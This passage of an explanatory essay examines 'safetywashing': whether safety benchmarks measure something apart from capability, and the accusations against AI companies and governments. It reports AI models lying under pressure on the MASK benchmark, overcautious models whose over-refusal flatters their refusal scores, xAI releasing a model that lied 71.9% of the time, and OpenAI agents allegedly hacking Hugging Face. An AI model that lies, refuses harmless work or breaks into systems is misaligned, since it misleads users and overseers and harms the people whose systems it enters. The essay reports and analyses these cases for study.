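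Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers. They used a standard statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability θ of the AI model and the difficulty b of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this equation once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used each version to predict the fifth of the answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict those answers noticeably better than a single ability.

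They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the predictions by an average of only 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks, and by the same amount for pairs with one ethics benchmark and one capability benchmark. By this measure, the ethics benchmarks were about as close to the capability benchmarks as the capability benchmarks were to each other.

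Refusal and over-refusal differed from the others, with an improvement of 0.062. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A developer who reported only refusal scores could therefore make an overcautious model look excellent.

Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test that developers still report, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation strength was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. A model might get a BBQ question wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. If the text doesn't say whether Maria or John is strong, for example, either flaw might lead the model to pick John. The result is less damning than it sounds, however, because bias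 benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that even a moderate correlation between BBQ and reasoning benchmarks would be stronger. Desai and colleagues accept that these weak correlations may reflect the many meanings of "bias" rather than bad tests.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as sharing a concept. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests that a language model grades.

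This suggests that answer format may explain part of the pattern in Ren and colleagues' results. Most of their capability benchmarks are multiple-choice, and so are several of the safety benchmarks that correlate highly with capability, while the jailbreak tests use free-form answers and have negative correlations. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also uses free-form answers and its correlation was 78.7%.

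### Two ways to read a negative correlation

The two studies treat negative correlations differently. Desai and colleagues ask how much a benchmark overlaps with capability, so they consider the strength of a correlation but not its sign. They count the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks as overlapping with capability even though more capable models do worse on them. Ren and colleagues ask whether a developer could raise a score by scaling, and conclude that benchmarks like WMDP, with correlations below −80%, are generally "not prone to safetywashing".

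Both are reasonable for their purposes. A safety score that falls reliably as capability rises adds little information to a capability score. Ren and colleagues are right that scaling will not raise such a score, but a company could raise it by releasing a weaker model, which would look safe on WMDP simply because it could answer few of the questions correctly.

AgentHarm has a similar weakness. Its safety score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the eighteen models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The safety score does not show whether a model refused the tasks or was unable to complete them.

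### A constant answer that beats real models

Wang and colleagues also found that a model could get a respectable score on R-Judge without judging anything. The benchmark's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

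F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the highest share of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

Changing the metric solves one problem and creates another:

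| R-Judge metric | Always "unsafe" | Always "safe" | Correlation with MMLU (20 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of recall and specificity) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Specificity | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |

If a low correlation with capability were the only criterion, specificity would be the metric to choose, but a model that calls everything safe gets a perfect specificity score. Balanced accuracy gives no advantage to a model that always answers "safe" or always answers "unsafe", but it correlates strongly with MMLU scores. Part of that correlation may arise because recognising danger in a long record takes some understanding.

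The same study contains some evidence that capability alone does not determine how safe a model is. In a larger set of 41 models, those with similar MMLU and GPQA scores differed by developer in how well they resisted jailbreaks and avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and the set included only a few models from each developer. But the differences are what one would expect if developers' choices affect safety separately from scale. Ren and colleagues want benchmarks to detect safety improvements of this kind.

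### MASK as an attempt at a better test

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark to isolate one such property, honesty. They built it from 1,500 examples written with human contributors, and they keep 500 private to detect overfitting to the public ones. Each example contains a checkable statement, such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it.

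*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. A model may have to contradict a well-known fact, hide facts given in its instructions, defend a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft, or write disinformation on request.

No model in MASK's main results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. To check the automated grading, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and reached the same verdict in 86.4% of them. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure to lie, and its own reports of having lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

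By Desai and colleagues' standard, the −59.9% correlation between MASK's honesty score and training compute counts as considerable overlap with capability. Some of the correlation may come from the scoring, which subtracts the share of lies from 1. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, the MASK researchers conclude that it has no belief and do not count its answer as a lie. Smaller models are inconsistent more often, so fewer of their answers can count as lies, and they may look more honest than they are.

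The benchmark is more reliable when researchers use it to compare versions of the same model. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. A technique that adjusts a model's internal representations raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. None of these gains came from training a larger model.

### From benchmark scores to actual harm

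Even a benchmark that is independent of capability may be a poor guide to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for predefined, known risks. It also found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how serious a failure is or how often the situation arises. In one of its examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Although these refusal rates are similar, the estimated rate of bad replies was about six times as high for hateful or toxic requests, partly because they were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations.

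Some of the people who build safety benchmarks share these doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and another feared that the results give developers "a false sense" of safety. Participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on internal tests, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, along with user logs and feedback. Five interviews with people recruited through professional networks and social media cannot establish how common this is, but where it happens, the scores a company publishes may have little to do with how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

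## The charge against AI companies and governments

AI companies also make safety claims that no benchmark can test. They publish safety policies, set up safety teams, make promises to governments and tell parents that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers. To accuse a company of safetywashing on these grounds, a critic has to compare its claims with its actions.

### Vaintrob's list and the "bludgeon" objection

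Lizka Vaintrob mainly criticized companies in *Beware safety-washing*, which appeared in January 2023 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The post lists several ways a company could look safe with little effort. It could pick whichever theory of safety is convenient, or talk about "safety" when it means only that its AI is unbiased and not hateful. It could set up a safety team and show it off to journalists, but give it little power. It could also promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy, although a company that did this would not really be pretending to address them.

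Vaintrob expected safetywashing to cause four harms. People get confused about what matters, like someone who wants to help the climate and concentrates on reusing towels. Some people work for or fund harmful companies because they don't know what those companies are doing. Everyone takes fewer precautions because things seem safer than they are. And a company that gets credit for safety without working on it has less reason to start. Honest competitors are also hurt, because they pay for real precautions and get no more credit than a company that only advertises them.

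One reader agreed that marketing is always cheaper than the real thing, but thought greenwashing importantly different because anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader also thought that work on bias is highly relevant to safety, since a developer who wants harmless AI in the future should probably learn to make it harmless now. "Safetywashing" might therefore become, in the reader's words, "a bludgeon against anyone who doesn't agree with your personal opinion".

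Vaintrob called this a good point, but doubted that people understand the climate or humane farming as well as the reader implied. Vaintrob worried mainly about developers who find safety hard, know how to reduce bias, and work on that instead and call it safety. The reader then described a different researcher, who takes misaligned weapons and faulty medical systems seriously but finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy. That researcher really is making AI safer, but could still be accused of safetywashing. The reader liked Vaintrob's suggestion that people say "existential safety" when that is what they mean.

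The objection is a good one against accusations that depend on a contested theory of what makes AI safe, but it is much weaker when a company breaks its own rules or gets a fact wrong. For example, a critic doesn't need a theory of safety to show that a company promised its safety team money and never paid it.

### The Bletchley summit

Governments were the next target. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted world leaders and technology companies at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology wrote that the policy discussion increasingly looked like "safety washing".

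Dobbe complained that Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, who in Dobbe's view had an abysmal safety record at Tesla and Twitter, and that the guest list left out groups that AI systems were already harming. But Dobbe's main argument comes from safety engineering, the discipline that tries to prevent accidents in nuclear power and aviation. Dobbe wrote that companies' safety teams work on the model itself, using human feedback to make its output more acceptable and reliable, and that more reliable software is not necessarily safer.

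A system is reliable if it does the same job correctly every time, whereas its safety depends on what happens when people use it. For example, a hospital chatbot that always gave the correct adult dose of a drug would be reliable, but it could kill a child if a nurse forgot to mention the patient's age. More training on adult doses would not help, but requiring a pharmacist to check every prescription might. Dobbe added that large language models are so flexible and complex that nobody can specify everything they should and should not do, and therefore nobody can certify their quality. On this view, a "safe frontier model" is a contradiction in terms, and the companies' methods provide only a "safety veneer".

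Dobbe also rejected certification, citing the Peanut Corporation of America. Its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, had staff retest peanuts for salmonella until they got a negative result. Nine people died, and Parnell received a 28-year prison sentence. Dobbe expected AI companies to retest their models until they passed, too. This is a good argument against letting the seller run the tests, but a weaker one against certification, because aviation, one of Dobbe's own examples of good practice, relies heavily on it.

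Dobbe's article makes the charge against the people Scholl was writing for. Scholl considered alignment research real safety work and worried that ordinary product development would pass for it. Dobbe thought alignment research was itself safetywashing, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from documented harms. Vaintrob had warned of nearly the reverse, that companies might talk about bias to avoid the harder problem. The underlying disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether governments that prepare for one neglect people whom AI is hurting now. Dobbe cited Politico's reporting that fellows with billionaire backing were promoting the existential-risk agenda inside the British and American governments. This is some evidence of influence, but it does not show that either government would otherwise have done more about present harms.

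### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It is a safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic would pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

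Version 3.0 replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now committed to delaying dangerous development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under this wording, Anthropic would not have to wait if it believed its competitors were close behind. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for published risk reports and outside review of them. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

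Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and was dropping it to show that it was "open for business". This is much the same charge as safetywashing, though Khlaaf did not use the word there. Like Dobbe, Khlaaf also argued that Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that today's AI can do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors.

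Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, which never came. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

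Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later argued for replacing it, gave a further reason. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that the old rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities being tested for. If a test result could halt the company, everyone involved had a motive to find the result reassuring. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. If his account is right, a strict promise can make a company's safety testing less honest, which is a serious argument for a looser promise and also for having someone else do the testing.

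Anthropic announced the change openly, so the new policy is a poor example of safetywashing. The charge fits the old promise better, if the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. People who followed the policy closely disagree about this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones. This person thought the policy was clearly written as unconditional. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy then. Even if the company meant the promise and later regretted it, the promise would still have misled anyone who took a job there because of it.

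Anthropic's other conduct is mixed. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, says Anthropic endorsed the bill, then complied with it by publishing a separate and much thinner document. Anthropic was therefore legally bound only by vague promises, and its detailed ones remained voluntary. But Axios reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. A company that only wanted to appear willing to do business would probably have given way, though Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

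Gallagher's clearest example of a company ignoring its own rules is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. The problem is clear without a theory of AI safety, because xAI chose both the test and the limit.

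### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. No court has yet tested these allegations.

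The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and fed people's delusions. They also say that OpenAI looked safer than it was, partly because of its nonprofit status, which it has largely abandoned, and its pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not fulfil. They also object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026) adds that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

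This is essentially a charge of safetywashing, though the public accusations are blunter. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans".

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls and stronger safeguards. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate this version. The states reply that the current product may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

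Bird explained that the attorneys general sued separately so that each could use their own state's consumer fraud law, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. These laws vary, but many resemble the federal one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law, set out its test in a policy statement on deception (1983). A company deceives consumers if

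- it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead them,
- a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled, and
- the matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material. It generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it once rejected a company's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was exaggeration of this kind.

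A company can break the law while sincerely believing that its product is safe, because intent is not part of the test. Evidence of intent still helps the FTC's case. The FTC presumes that a reading of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended it, and that a claim mattered to buyers if the seller knew it was false. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, has taken on a heavier burden. Its suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and fraud normally requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

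Some of the states' examples look stronger than others under a test like the FTC's. An age rating is a specific claim to parents, who might well keep a child off the app without that rating. The states also say that OpenAI falsely calls ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable", which a court might dismiss as ordinary boasting. The pledge about computing power might be the best example of safetywashing in the lawsuits and one of the weakest legally. It matters a great deal to people who follow AI safety, but it probably didn't affect many people's decision to use a chatbot.

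At the announcement in Iowa, Bird quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in an interview that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark fits poorly with a claim of deception, because Altman was publicly admitting that there would be harm. But the admission may not help OpenAI much, because few parents choosing an app will have read the interview, and in the FTC's view even accurate text directly below a false headline may not correct it.

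The states also accuse OpenAI of building rogue agents, citing a July 2026 incident in which its agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the suits seek to restrict self-improving AI models unless a developer can show that they are aligned with human values. A much less capable system could not have carried out the hack, which makes it hard to maintain Dobbe's earlier claim that the inherent risks of frontier models have nothing to do with their capabilities. The attorneys general evidently think they can protect today's users and worry about runaway AI at the same time.

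### Safety researchers inside AI companies

Some critics also apply the word to individual safety researchers at AI companies, including sincere ones. In an online argument about what "safetywashing" means, one critic used it for research that the employer's financial and reputational interests have substantially skewed. In this critic's view, such researchers' mistakes tend to suit the company, or their work as a whole makes more sense as a response to incentives, perhaps an unconscious one, than as a neutral attempt to reduce risk. The critic admitted that this is generally hard to judge.

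The person on the other side was surprised that anyone used the word this way. They had been arguing that the character of the people supervising the research matters, and did not necessarily expect a junior researcher who wants a job to stand up to a mentor. Good character helps when people notice the pressure. Karnofsky noticed it at Anthropic and believed the company had resisted it. But the critic was describing pressure that people don't notice, and a researcher's confidence in their own judgement is poor evidence that it is absent. A better check would be for outsiders to repeat the company's tests and see whether its errors lean in one direction.

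Others argued about blame. One participant proposed saying explicitly that the skew is usually accidental, and jokingly suggested the term "safetywishing". Another answered that a scientist who provides a tobacco company with a fig leaf of safety research is responsible for it, even if they have persuaded themselves that the work is fine. The reply was that blame makes people defensive. It gave the example of a passenger who unknowingly crushes a stranger's food on a crowded train, and who will probably apologise if someone points it out but will be baffled by a demand for accountability. Avoiding blame seems right when persuading a colleague. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the company's research, who needs to know how skewed the research is, whoever is at fault.

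A safety team can mislead people even when its research is excellent. A commenter on Vaintrob's post accused Google DeepMind and OpenAI of "existential safety washing", because people worried about AI had been "far too placated" by the mere existence of the companies' safety teams. This complaint is about how outsiders react to the teams, so better research would not answer it and might even make the teams more reassuring.

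### Danger as advertising

Other critics make almost the opposite charge, that AI companies advertise the dangers of their technology to make it look powerful. Such warnings may impress some customers and put off others, and may be true either way. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that engineers, investors and corporate buyers took the warnings from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a sign of diligence, but that the warnings may be turning the wider public against AI. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI, and Altman wrote that he "thought this was satire".
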